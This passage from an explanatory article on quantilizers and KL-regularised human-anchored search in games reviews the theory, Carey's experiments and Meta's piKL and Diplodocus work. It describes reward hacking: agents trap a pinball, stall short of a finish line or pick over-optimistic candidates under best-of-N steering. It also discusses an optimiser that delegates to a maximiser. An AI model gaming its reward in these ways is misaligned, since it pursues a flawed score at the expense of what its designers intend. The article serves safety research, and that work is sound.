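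The result would be different if the program's errors were small and spread evenly over the moves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment* that whether optimising a measure backfires depends critically on how the gap between the measure and the true goal is distributed. Optimisation is more likely to do harm when the distribution has a long tail, meaning that some gaps are rare but very large. The program's error on move D is a gap of this kind.

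Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with the same limit on cost. If a strategy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, it breaks the limit when all the hidden cost comes from that action. A strategy that stays within the limit for every possible hidden cost must therefore keep each action's probability at or below D(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the highest average score under that cap by giving the best action its full allowance, then the next best, until the probabilities add up to 1.

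The proof assumes that the designer knows nothing about where the hidden costs are. A designer who knew that the highest scores were unreliable would do better to discard the top 2% and draw from the next 8%. The agent in the example would then always play C and win 70% of the time.

### How strong a quantilizer can be

The same cap that limits hidden cost also limits playing strength. Suppose that the quality of single games in an archive, measured on a rating scale, follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1500 and a standard deviation of 200. If a quantilizer draws whole games from the top fraction q, their average quality is

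1500 + 200 × φ(z) / q

where z is the point on the standard normal curve that has a fraction q of the area above it, and φ(z) is the height of the curve there. For q = 0.1, z is 1.28 and φ(z) is 0.1755, which gives 1851.

| q | Average quality | Largest possible increase in hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1500 | none |
| 0.5 | 1660 | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 1851 | 10 times |
| 0.01 | 2033 | 100 times |
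| 0.001 | 2173 | 1,000 times |
| 0.000001 | 2490 | 1,000,000 times |

Each tenfold increase in the limit adds fewer points than the last. The bottom rows are also correct only if the normal curve still fits the archive's rarest games, and it may not.

If the score is accurate, a quantilizer with any q below 1 performs better than the pool average. Whether it also beats the best demonstrator depends on how much the players differ. If the best demonstrator's games average 1900, a 0.1-quantilizer averages less than that and a 0.01-quantilizer averages more.

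A quantilizer over whole games falls far short of the support limit. If humans find the best move half the time, independently on each move, they play a flawless 40-move game with probability 0.5^40, or about 9 in 10 trillion. A 0.01-quantilizer can make such a game at most 100 times as likely, which raises the probability to at most about 9 in 100 billion. For even a 50% chance, q would have to be about 2 in a trillion, which would make the limit on hidden cost meaningless.

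### Quantilizing each move instead of the whole game

These figures treat a whole game as a single action. A real player can't sample a complete game, because the opponent chooses half the moves. For tasks with many steps, Carey treats an entire policy as the action, so the quantilizer samples one complete way of playing and uses it for the whole game. Applying the quantilizer separately to each move is simpler, but then the departures allowed at each move multiply together over the game.

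At q = 0.5, each move can become twice as likely as under the base distribution, so a sequence of 40 moves can become 2^40 (about a trillion) times as likely. If humans find the best move half the time and the score ranks the moves correctly, this quantilizer plays the best move every time, even though q = 0.5 sounds like a mild setting. The limit on the hidden cost of a whole game also rises to about a trillion times the human average, so it no longer offers any practical protection.

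Keeping a 40-move game within a factor of 100 requires a q of about 0.89 on each move. This raises the chance of finding the best move from 50% to only 56%, or from 20 best moves per game to 22.4. A 0.01-quantilizer that ranks whole games by their number of best moves has the same overall limit but averages 28.3, because it can select the rare games that went well from start to finish. The per-move version must split the limit equally among the 40 moves.

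The per-move version loses the most protection when hidden costs come from combinations of actions. If the moves were 40 unrelated decisions whose costs add up, q = 0.5 would at most double each cost, and therefore the total. Combinations can be much worse. For example, a trading program might buy or sell one share every minute, with a base probability of 50% for each. Its designer doesn't know that another computer records the trades as ones and zeros, and after a million minutes runs the record as software. At q = 0.5 on each trade, the program can choose every digit, so it could write any software of that length. Each trade would look normal, but the base distribution would almost never produce a harmful program. A quantilizer over the whole sequence would almost never produce one either, unless q were extremely small.

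Departures from human play also multiply from move to move when a clone plays at low temperature. If the most popular move has a probability of 50% in every position, a clone that always plays it is about a trillion times as likely as the demonstrators to produce the resulting sequence of 40 moves. So ChessFormer at temperature 0.001 may depart much further from its players than a 0.01-quantilizer over whole games would, even though it has no score to maximise. The guarantee for exact imitation therefore doesn't cover its popular moves, though this doesn't show that they do great hidden harm.

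Later theory looks for a limit that suits sequences of decisions better. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, continues her earlier work on tasks where each action leads to a new state, such as a new position in a game. A hidden penalty may apply in any state, but its average under a reference policy, such as the human one, is at most 1. A "quantilal" policy has the best guaranteed result after subtracting the worst possible penalty. It maximises

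expected reward − η × (largest ratio of its visits to a state to the reference policy's visits)

where η sets how heavily the penalty counts. Limiting visits to states, instead of the probability of each move, takes into account how earlier moves lead to later positions, so small departures can't multiply unnoticed.

Kosoy shows that an algorithm can find an exact quantilal policy in polynomial time, so the work doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. But the algorithm has to handle every state, and chess has far too many positions for that to be practical. The theory also attaches penalties to individual states, so it would cover the trading program only if each state included the full record of past trades.

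*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies a different version of quantilization for agents that move between states. The agent explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. If only a small fraction of states have false observed rewards, the agent's average loss over time is close to zero. With 100 states above the threshold, five of them false, it picks a false one 5% of the time, while a maximiser might go straight to one. But a reward threshold doesn't set a fixed limit on departure from human play. If only the five false states were above the threshold, the agent would always choose one of them.

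### Best-of-n sampling, conditioning and divergence penalties

Best-of-n sampling, a simple relative of quantilization, draws n actions from the base distribution and uses the one with the highest score. It can only choose an action that appears among the n draws, so no action becomes more than n times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The limit on hidden cost is therefore the same as for a quantilizer, with n in place of 1/q.

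In the archive with a mean of 1500 and a standard deviation of 200, the best of 10 games averages about 1808 and the best of 100 about 2002. Quantilizers with the same limits reach 1851 and 2033. A system can get closer to the first quantilizer by drawing 1,000 games and picking one at random from the best 100, which averages close to 1851 and still makes no game more than 10 times as likely. A moderate quantilizer is therefore easy to approximate with a good clone and a score. With a very small q, the system needs many more draws to find a game that rare. In the example of the flawless game, finding one would take about a trillion draws on average.

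Return conditioning is also closely related to quantilization. If each action has a fixed score, conditioning a clone on a score in the top 10% gives the same policy as a 0.1-quantilizer. The two methods differ when luck affects the result. In the earlier chess position where half the players force a draw and half launch an unsound attack, a model conditioned on winning always attacks, while a 0.5-quantilizer that ranks moves by their average result always forces the draw.

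Conditioning on a result still limits how far the model can depart from human play. By Bayes' rule, if the result occurs in a fraction p of games, conditioning on it makes no move more than 1/p times as likely. In this position 10% of games are wins, so the limit is a factor of 10, although the attack becomes only twice as likely. Conditioning can therefore keep hidden harm within a known limit and still make play worse, because it selects partly for luck.

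A third approach subtracts a penalty for departing from the base distribution. Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence for this. It takes the logarithm of how many times likelier the new policy makes each action, and averages this over the actions that the new policy chooses. If γ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

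D(a) × e^(score / γ)

A KL penalty limits the average departure but not the largest one. Suppose a policy raises an action's probability from one in a million to 10% and shrinks all the others in proportion. The KL divergence is about 1.06, less than half the 2.3 that a 0.1-quantilizer can reach. Yet the action has become 100,000 times as likely, and if it does great hidden harm, the expected harm may rise by the same factor. The quantilizer would limit the increase to a factor of 10.

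KL divergence belongs to a family called Rényi divergences, in which a parameter α sets how much weight the largest departures get. At α = 1 the measure is KL divergence. As α approaches infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities for any action, and the best policy under that penalty is a quantilizer. Values in between give compromise policies, which don't have the quantilizer's fixed cap on each action.

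### When imitating or optimising gives a better guarantee

Taylor's guarantee assumes that the hidden cost is never negative, so the score may overestimate an action but never underestimate it. Carey drops this assumption. He splits an action's true performance into the proxy reward and an implicit reward, which covers everything the proxy leaves out and is negative where there is a hidden cost. He calls the demonstrations k-adequate if their average implicit reward is at least −k. The idea is that a teacher who forgets to mention a fault should still rarely commit it.

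Carey then compares strategies by their worst possible performance across all implicit rewards that meet this condition. The best strategy depends on how large the implicit reward can be in each direction.

| Implicit reward | Best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | Quantilizing | Quantilizer's average score − k/q |
| Never below −c | Optimising or imitating, whichever guarantees more | Highest score − c, or demonstrators' average score − k |
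| No limit either way | Imitating | Demonstrators' average score − k |

In the first case, the designer still has to choose q. For the five chess moves above, k is 1.6 percentage points, and q = 0.4 gives the best guarantee, 59.5%. If the designer could only be sure that the average hidden cost of human play was below 10 points, imitation would guarantee 45.4% and the 0.4-quantilizer only 38.5%. Imitation is also best if all actions score nearly the same, because departing from human play then gains little.

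Carey extends the first case to scores that can underestimate an action by up to c, which lowers the guarantee by a further (1/q − 1) × c. If c is 5 points, the 0.4-quantilizer's guarantee drops to 52.0%, below the 53.8% for imitation. Underestimates of common moves can now offset overestimates of rare ones, so the average over human play still looks acceptable. The quantilizer may then discard the common moves and keep the overestimated rare ones.

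In the second case, no action can be worse than its score by more than c, so an optimiser might as well choose the highest score. A quantilizer could lose the full c on every action it keeps if all the hidden benefits come from the actions it discards. Its average score is also usually lower than the optimiser's. (Carey's theorem is worded as if no strategy could guarantee more than either figure in the table. His proof supports a weaker claim, that none can guarantee more than the higher of the two.)

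If hidden costs and benefits can be arbitrarily large, any departure from the demonstrators' play can be disastrous. Suppose that humans choose A and B equally often, while an agent chooses A 60% of the time. If A has a hidden cost of 1,000 points and B a hidden benefit of 1,000, the humans average zero and the agent loses 200 on average. If the hidden cost and benefit are each a million points, the agent's average loss is 200,000.

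A chess game can't go this badly, since a player can lose at most one point. In *When to use quantilization*, a post on the same analysis, Carey thinks the case with no limit on losses is a better model of a fully general, autonomous task, where actions can have complex effects far into the future. In that case, imitation is the only strategy with a guarantee. But he writes that it can basically produce only "speed-superintelligence", not "quality-superintelligence". A model that imitates chess players who think for half an hour per game might play just as well in seconds and beat them at blitz. But if it imitates them exactly, its games are no better than their half-hour games.

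Carey argues that quantilizers are useful only if doing somewhat better than a human is enough. People must also convey everything important through either the score or the demonstrations, and the system must not make large unseen benefits less frequent. He leaves open whether any realistic and important task meets these conditions.

### Objections to quantilization

One objection is that a quantilizer is equivalent to an optimiser that can send only a short message. If strategies are drawn at random from the base distribution and put in a fixed list, the first 100 or so probably include one in the top 1%. An optimiser can identify it with about seven bits, which are enough to number 128 items, and so does about as well as a 0.01-quantilizer. The reverse also holds if the base distribution gives more weight to strategies with short descriptions, because a strategy that takes seven bits to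 describe then makes up a reasonable share of the distribution. By this argument, anyone who doesn't trust a powerful optimiser limited to short messages shouldn't trust a quantilizer either.

The comparison is useful for measuring strength. A 0.01-quantilizer over whole games gets about 6.6 bits of selection, while a flawless game in the example above takes 40 bits. But equal performance doesn't mean equal risk. An optimiser that picks the best of 128 samples of human play makes no game more than 128 times as likely as it was under human play, whereas one that can send any seven-bit message might use it to switch on a chess engine. Human play doesn't favour strategies just because they have short descriptions, so the argument that the two are equivalent doesn't carry over to a human base distribution.

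A more serious objection is that human behaviour may be an unsafe base. Suppose that players secretly copy an engine's moves in one of every 10,000 games in an archive, and that these games get the highest scores. A 0.01-quantilizer over whole games would then cheat in up to 1% of its games, and a 0.0001-quantilizer could cheat in all of them. The quantilizer's guarantee would still hold, because it only compares the system with its demonstrators. A reply in the discussion below *When to use quantilization* makes a similar point about choosing teachers by their test results. If every teacher inflates the results as much as possible, there may be no limit on how misleading the scores are, and choosing at random from the top scorers offers little protection.

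The cheating example also bears on an older worry that an agent that settles for a good enough result might achieve it by building or consulting a maximiser. MIRI replies that a quantilizer would avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under its base distribution. This works when q is much larger than the share of human actions that involve delegating, but not when q is about as small as that share.

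MIRI also acknowledges that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. If everyday decisions have large unforeseen consequences, the good and bad consequences may roughly cancel out in human behaviour, but a quantilizer can make the bad ones more likely without doing the same for the good ones. The same problem appears in Carey's analysis once the score can underestimate an action.

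The base distribution doesn't have to come from human play. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution over the available options. With 30 legal chess moves, a 0.1-quantilizer of this kind picks at random from the three with the highest scores. It could be much stronger than one with a human base, but any harm that the scores miss is limited only relative to the harm from a player who moves at random.

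A quantilizer can also miss a strong move because its human base almost never plays it. If the base model gives a recapture a 99.9% probability, a 0.1-quantilizer plays all other moves combined at most 1% of the time, even if one of them wins immediately. A pool of different players usually provides more variety than one predictable player.

Limits in the clone can have the same effect. Suppose a master finds a deep combination half the time by calculating, but a clone that can't calculate gives its first move a probability of only one in 10,000. To play that move reliably, a quantilizer that uses the clone would need a q of about 0.0001. Its hidden cost could then be up to 10,000 times the clone's, even though the move isn't unusual for the master.

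Sampling is slow at such a small q, so a developer would want to train a network to act like a quantilizer directly. According to a comment on Forethought's newsletter, how to do this is an open problem. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the LessWrong forum, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That seems too pessimistic for moderate values of q, where drawing 1,000 samples from a clone and choosing from the best 100 is already a good approximation.

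## Quantilizers and human-anchored search tested in games

Carey tested quantilizers in three simple computer games, each with a score that leaves out part of what the designer wants. In chess, Go and the board game Diplomacy, researchers at Meta instead tested programs that search for better moves than a clone would play, with a penalty for departing from human play.

### Three games with flawed scores

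In each of Carey's games, the agent receives one score while Carey judges it by another.

| Game | Score the agent receives | True performance | Human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far to the right the car is at each step | Minus one point per step | 901 |
| Hopper | Average forward lean at the ankle | Time survived plus distance travelled | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | In-game score | In-game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 |

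Mountain Car puts a car in a valley, with the finish line up the hill on the right. A reinforcement learner that optimised the flawed score stayed on that hill without crossing the line, because crossing it ends the game and the scoring. In Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot, the learner leaned forward until it fell over. In Video Pinball, the learner trapped the ball between the upper-right bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely and keep earning points.

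Carey played the Mountain Car games himself. He and a student volunteer spent about four hours producing the Hopper games, and the pinball games come from a public archive. (His counts for the two Hopper players add up to 3,735, so one of the figures is probably a slip.)

To build a quantilizer, he ranked the recorded games by the flawed score, kept the top fraction q and trained a clone on only those games. He did this for q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs each, and compared the results with a clone trained on all the games. Chen and colleagues used the same method for their clone of the top 10%, but with a correct score.

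In all three games, the reinforcement learner got a high score but performed badly, and the quantilizers outperformed it. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer also did substantially better than plain imitation of all the games, while quantilizers with larger q did only slightly better. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation.

The paper's abstract goes further, claiming that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks". The description published with the code says that quantilization beats both imitation and reinforcement learning in every game, but it beats imitation only in Hopper.

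The quantilizer probably worked in Hopper because the flawed score was a good guide to performance within the range of human play. People whose robots leaned forward also tended to travel further, so the 1% of games with the most lean were better than average. The score is misleading only when an agent leans much further than the human players did.

Of the three games, only Video Pinball meets the requirement of Taylor's guarantee that the hidden reward can never be positive. Even there, the guarantee only limits how badly a quantilizer can do, and doesn't promise that it will beat imitation. The pinball quantilizers also didn't clearly score higher as q fell, even on the score that Carey had used to select their training games. They seem to have failed to learn what made those games good, which is a different problem from learning to exploit the score.

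In Mountain Car, the flawed score did rise as q fell, but true performance stayed somewhat below that of imitation. This looks more like a quantilizer starting to optimize the flawed score at the expense of the real goal, though too little training data could also have lowered its performance.

### The cost of keeping only the best 1%

At q = 0.01, a quantilizer learns from about 38 games in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. Four games are very few for a deep network that has to learn pinball from the screen. For demonstrators whose moves vary, Foster and colleagues proved an upper bound on a clone's shortfall that shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so cutting an archive to a hundredth of its size makes the bound ten times as large.

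Lowering q thus gives the clone better games to copy but makes it copy them less accurately, and in a small archive the loss of accuracy can outweigh the improvement in the games. Sampling many games from a clone of the whole archive and choosing among the best, as described earlier, avoids this trade-off, but the program must be able to replay the game freely before committing to a choice.

Training on few games also weakens the safety guarantee. A quantilizer must never take an action that has zero probability under human play, but a clone trained on 38 games will often reach unfamiliar situations and do things there that no human did.

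Carey's Hopper agents break this rule more directly. The human players could push each joint forward, push it backward or leave it alone, always at full force. The clones applied the average of their predictions. If a clone assigned 60% probability to a forward push and 40% to a backward one, it pushed forward at a fifth of full force, which no human player could have done. The comparison in Hopper is still fair, because the clone trained on all the games also averaged its predictions. But Taylor's guarantee doesn't cover the winning quantilizer.

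Carey compared his quantilizers with clones, not with the best human player in each game. Beating a clone trained on all the demonstrators' games is roughly equivalent to beating the average demonstrator, so the Hopper result doesn't show that a quantilizer can beat its best demonstrator.

### A penalty for leaving human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method called piKL. A clone of human players serves as an anchor, and the program looks for the policy that maximises

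expected value − λ × KL divergence of the policy from the clone

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If τ(a) is the clone's probability for action a and Q(a) is the value the search estimates for it, the best policy gives a the probability

π(a) = τ(a) × e^(Q(a) / λ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the formula for KL penalties from the discussion of quantilization, with a human clone as the base distribution and a search supplying the score.

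Suppose a clone considers three chess moves, and the search estimates the chance of winning after each.

| Move | Estimated chance of winning | Clone | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | 65.0% | 34.4% |
| B | 60% | 29% | 32.9% | 38.8% |
| C | 90% | 1% | 2.1% | 26.8% |

At λ = 0.1, the exponents are 5, 6 and 9. Move A gets a weight of 0.7 × e^5, or about 104, B gets 0.29 × e^6, or 117, and C gets 0.01 × e^9, or 81. Dividing each weight by the total of 302 gives the last column. At λ = 0.5, the exponents are only 1, 1.2 and 1.8, so the policy stays close to the clone.

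If the clone assigns a move zero probability, piKL does too. The support limit therefore still applies, though in practice it rules out few moves.

### Chess and Go

For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues did not need a new algorithm. They used the kind of tree search that AlphaGo and AlphaZero use, which builds up lines of play by repeatedly choosing the move with the highest value of

Q(move) + c × τ(move) × √(total visits) / (visits to this move + 1)

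The second term steers the search towards moves to which the clone assigns high probability, and its effect on a move fades as the search visits that move more often. Jacob and colleagues explain that the resulting policy approximately maximises value minus a KL penalty, whose strength depends on c. In their experiments, each search made 50 visits and the effective λ was about c/7, on a scale where a win counts 1 and a loss −1. With a hundred times as many visits, λ would be a tenth of that, so a longer search moves further from human play unless c is increased.

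The chess experiments used the Maia networks, and the Go experiments used a clone trained on about 73,000 professional games. Both kinds of network also estimate who will win, and they learned this from the same human games. The table compares search against the 1900-level Maia network and the Go clone, each playing without search. Each win rate comes from about 1,000 games at temperature 0.3, with draws counted as half a win.

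| c | Chess: human moves predicted | Chess: score against clone | Go: human moves predicted | Go: score against clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 62.4% | 58.1% | 63.3% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 72.3% | 58.3% | 74.1% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 86.1% | 58.5% | 85.3% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.9% | 58.1% | 94.4% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.7% | 57.1% | 97.0% |

At c = 2, search added more than 300 Elo points in both games and also predicted human moves better than the clone did. The added strength came with worse prediction only at c = 0.5. Earlier chess research had found that search made predictions of human moves significantly worse, but Jacob and colleagues point out that this research used a standard engine's settings. Those settings evidently let the search depart too far from human play.

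Under a strong penalty, part of the gain comes from denoising, or avoiding the clone's random slips. At temperature 1, the chess program with c = 10 scored 72.2% against the clone, a lead of about 166 Elo points. At temperature 0.3, which removes many of those slips, the lead shrank to about 88 points. With c at 1 or below, lowering the temperature barely changed the lead, so the program's strength at those settings comes from looking ahead.

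The improvement in prediction suggests that the search supplies planning that the clones lack. The improvement was larger for stronger players, at 1.1 percentage points for those rated around 1900 and only 0.2 points for those around 1100. For the 1900-level players, it was also larger in slow games, at 2.2 points when they had 15 minutes each plus 15 seconds per move and 0.8 points when they had three minutes. People plan more when they are stronger or have more time, which fits the earlier explanation for why maia9 plays below its rating band.

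Jacob and colleagues did not test these programs against people. If the full 300-point gain carried over to games against people, it would lift maia9 from below its band to above it, but a program's lead over its own clone often overstates its lead over other opponents. The experiment therefore shows that anchored search beats the clone, but not whether it beats the best demonstrator.

### Why self-play fails with human partners

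In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. Everyone submits orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, and players usually need this help even though only one can win. The researchers used the "no-press" version, in which players can't send messages and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

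If nobody wins, each player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of the squares for all players. A player with 10 centres scores 34% if three others hold 8 each. Seven equally strong players average one seventh each, or 14.3%.

In chess or Go, a program that learns from self-play can in principle reach a strategy that no opponent beats on average. There is no such guarantee in games where several players need each other's help. Suppose a German army can support a French attack on either Belgium or Burgundy, and the support counts only if France makes that attack. A program that has practised with copies of itself that always attack Burgundy will learn to support that attack. If 80% of human players would attack Belgium, it wastes its support 80% of the time. More self-play won't correct this, because supporting the Burgundy attack works in self-play.

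DORA, an earlier Diplomacy program, learned without human games. It became superhuman in a two-player version but played poorly in the full game with anyone except copies of itself.

Because the players move simultaneously, Jacob and colleagues replaced the tree search with simulated rounds of the current turn. In each round, every player draws an action approximately according to the piKL formula, where Q is the action's average value against the actions the other players have drawn so far. The search considers only actions suggested by the clone, up to 30 per player.

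With λ = 0.1, this program predicted human orders about as well as the clone did, and against six copies of the clone it scored 1.4 times as much as the clone itself. With a milder penalty, λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without any penalty and predicted human orders about 6% better. The score probably improved because the search used more realistic assumptions about the other six players.

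### Diplodocus in a tournament with people

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes Diplodocus, a program trained by combining anchored search with self-play. Diplodocus assumes that the other players are of several types, each with its own λ rather than a single shared value. Some types play close to the human clone, and others focus more on maximising their score. Diplodocus itself plays as one of the score-focused types, so it expects human-like behaviour from the other players without having to copy it.

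Diplodocus-Low was trained with types λ = 0.0001 and 0.1, while Diplodocus-High was trained with 0.01 and 0.1, which kept its practice games closer to human play.

Bakhtin and colleagues entered both in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people. The people knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. They received an hourly wage so that they had no financial reason to collude.

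Two older designs, DORA and BRBot, also took part. BRBot had trained to score as highly as possible against players who behave exactly like the clone. Each program played 50 games, and the Elo ranking covers the 43 participants with at least five games.

| Player | Elo rank | Elo | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4 |
| Highest-ranked human (13 games) | 2 | 162 | 25% ± 6 |
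| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4 |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4 |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3 |

Both versions of Diplodocus scored about three standard errors above an equal share of 14.3%. Their lead over the strongest people is much less certain. One person who played 57 games averaged 22%, five points below Diplodocus-High, and that gap is no larger than its standard error. Bakhtin and colleagues say the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans or BRBot, only that it plays at least at the level of the experts in this group. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

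These players weren't the demonstrators either, because the clone learned from an archive of other games. The tournament therefore shows that the program can compete with strong players, but not that it surpassed the best player in its data.

DORA's score is the clearest evidence for human anchoring, because DORA also used search and self-play but no human data. Three Diplomacy experts reviewed games by all four programs without knowing which was which. One wrote that DORA seemed to misjudge what humans were likely to do, citing a game in which it kept playing as if Russia would not attack. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about Diplodocus-Low, which one called exceptional and another called very weak.

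BRBot shows that copying humans too literally can also be a weakness. The clone blunders more often than people do, so a program trained to beat it learns to exploit mistakes that human opponents don't make. In piKL, the modelled opponents also try to score, so they make fewer gross blunders.

Starting from human play isn't enough by itself. In a separate test among programs, a program that began as a human clone and then learned from unrestricted self-play averaged 15%, compared with 28% for Diplodocus-High. Without the penalty, training gradually moved it away from human conventions. Five of the eight programs in the field used the same kind of search as Diplodocus, which probably favoured Diplodocus-High, but the margin is large.

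In November 2022, Meta announced Cicero, a program that extends this work to the full game and negotiates with the other players in writing.

### A cap compared with a penalty

The three-move example also shows how piKL differs from a quantilizer. Suppose the search estimates a 90% chance of winning after move C, but the true chance is 10%. A 0.1-quantilizer keeps C and part of B, so it plays C 10% of the time and B 90%.

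| Policy | Plays C | Estimated chance of winning | True chance of winning | KL divergence from clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 1% | 53.3% | 52.5% | 0 |
| piKL, λ = 0.5 | 2.1% | 54.1% | 52.5% | 0.01 |
| piKL, λ = 0.1 | 26.8% | 64.6% | 43.1% | 0.75 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 10% | 63.0% | 55.0% | 1.25 |

By KL divergence, piKL at λ = 0.1 stays closer to human play than the quantilizer does, but it plays the bad move more than twice as often and performs far worse. KL divergence averages over all moves, so piKL can offset a large departure from human play on C by keeping A. The quantilizer drops A entirely, but it never makes any move more than 10 times as likely as it is in human play.

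The two methods also respond differently to a larger error. At λ = 0.1, every 10 percentage points added to C's estimate multiply piKL's odds of choosing it by about 2.7. If the search estimated C's chance of winning at 100%, piKL would play it half the time, while the quantilizer would still play it 10% of the time. In a game such as pinball, where the score has no upper limit, a high enough estimate would make piKL choose C almost every time. Carey makes the same criticism of methods that add a reward for imitation to a reward for the score, and notes that their losses can be arbitrarily severe.

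When values have a fixed range, a KL penalty prevents any move from becoming more than e^(range/λ) times as likely as it is under the clone, but this cap is usually loose. For win probabilities, which range from 0 to 1, λ = 0.1 allows a factor of about 22,000. Guaranteeing a factor of at most 10 requires a λ of at least 0.43, and in the example a policy with that setting barely differs from the clone.

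Diplodocus used a much weaker penalty when it chose its own moves. After the first turn its λ was 0.0001, so in the formula above, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point in expected score multiplies an action's odds by 22,000. (The actual search runs for a limited number of rounds, which makes it less sensitive to values but also reduces the clone's influence.) The human influence on Diplodocus therefore came mostly from its training and from its predictions about other players. One of the experts said that Diplodocus-Low made some moves that he would not expect from a human but that were stronger than a human's.

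A penalty works better than a cap for predicting partners. A quantilizer uses only the ranking of moves, so in the example it would predict that a person never plays A, the move people choose 70% of the time. It would make the same prediction even if A were only slightly worse than B, whereas piKL would then keep both moves close to their human frequencies. A cap is more useful when the main danger is an error in the score. In Diplomacy, Meta's researchers used the game's own scoring rule and mostly needed protection against wrong assumptions about people.

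*MONA* (2025), a paper about preventing AI systems from exploiting their rewards, argues that a KL penalty measures distance from an imitation-like policy, which has no direct connection to how dangerous an action is. A harmless but unusual chess opening may count as a larger departure than a common move with a hidden flaw. A quantilizer's cap on each action has the same weakness, but it limits the total expected harm to a known multiple of the harm in human play, which a KL penalty can't do when scores have no fixed range.

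### Tests from 2025 and 2026

No published study from these two years appears to have tested a quantilizer with a human base in a board game. The closest recent test of its main idea is *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studied policies that control a robot from camera images and written instructions. At each choice, a program drew N candidate actions from the policy and picked one using predicted scores for safety and progress. As N grew, the program increasingly picked candidates whose scores were too optimistic.

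The paper then fixed N at 75 and tried softer selection, which spreads the choice over several high-scoring candidates. A setting called β controls how soft the selection is. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β approaches infinity the highest-scoring candidate is always chosen. The policy alone completed 43.8% of tasks safely. The better soft settings raised this by 8 to 9 percentage points, but most of the gain disappeared at β = 0.5, where selection is very soft. Soft selection combines the two limits, since it weighs candidates by their scores much as piKL does and can't make any action more than 75 times as likely as under the original policy.

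*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) trains simulated drivers by self-play for 20 billion steps, with a KL penalty for departing from a model that imitates human drivers. The penalty applies in situations the simulated driver reaches itself, so the imitation model continues to guide the driver even after its actions have led it away from the recorded situations. Like Diplomacy, driving depends on shared conventions, such as who goes first at a junction.

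In chess, *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) keeps a network close to a fixed reference while training it to play better without search, but the reference is a strong network that learned from search, not from people. The paper also reverses the usual direction of the KL penalty. The usual direction, which piKL uses in Diplomacy, mainly discourages moves that the reference almost never plays. The reversed penalty mainly discourages dropping moves that the reference does play, and it becomes infinite if the policy drops one entirely. By that measure, the 0.1-quantilizer in the example is infinitely far from human play because it never plays A.
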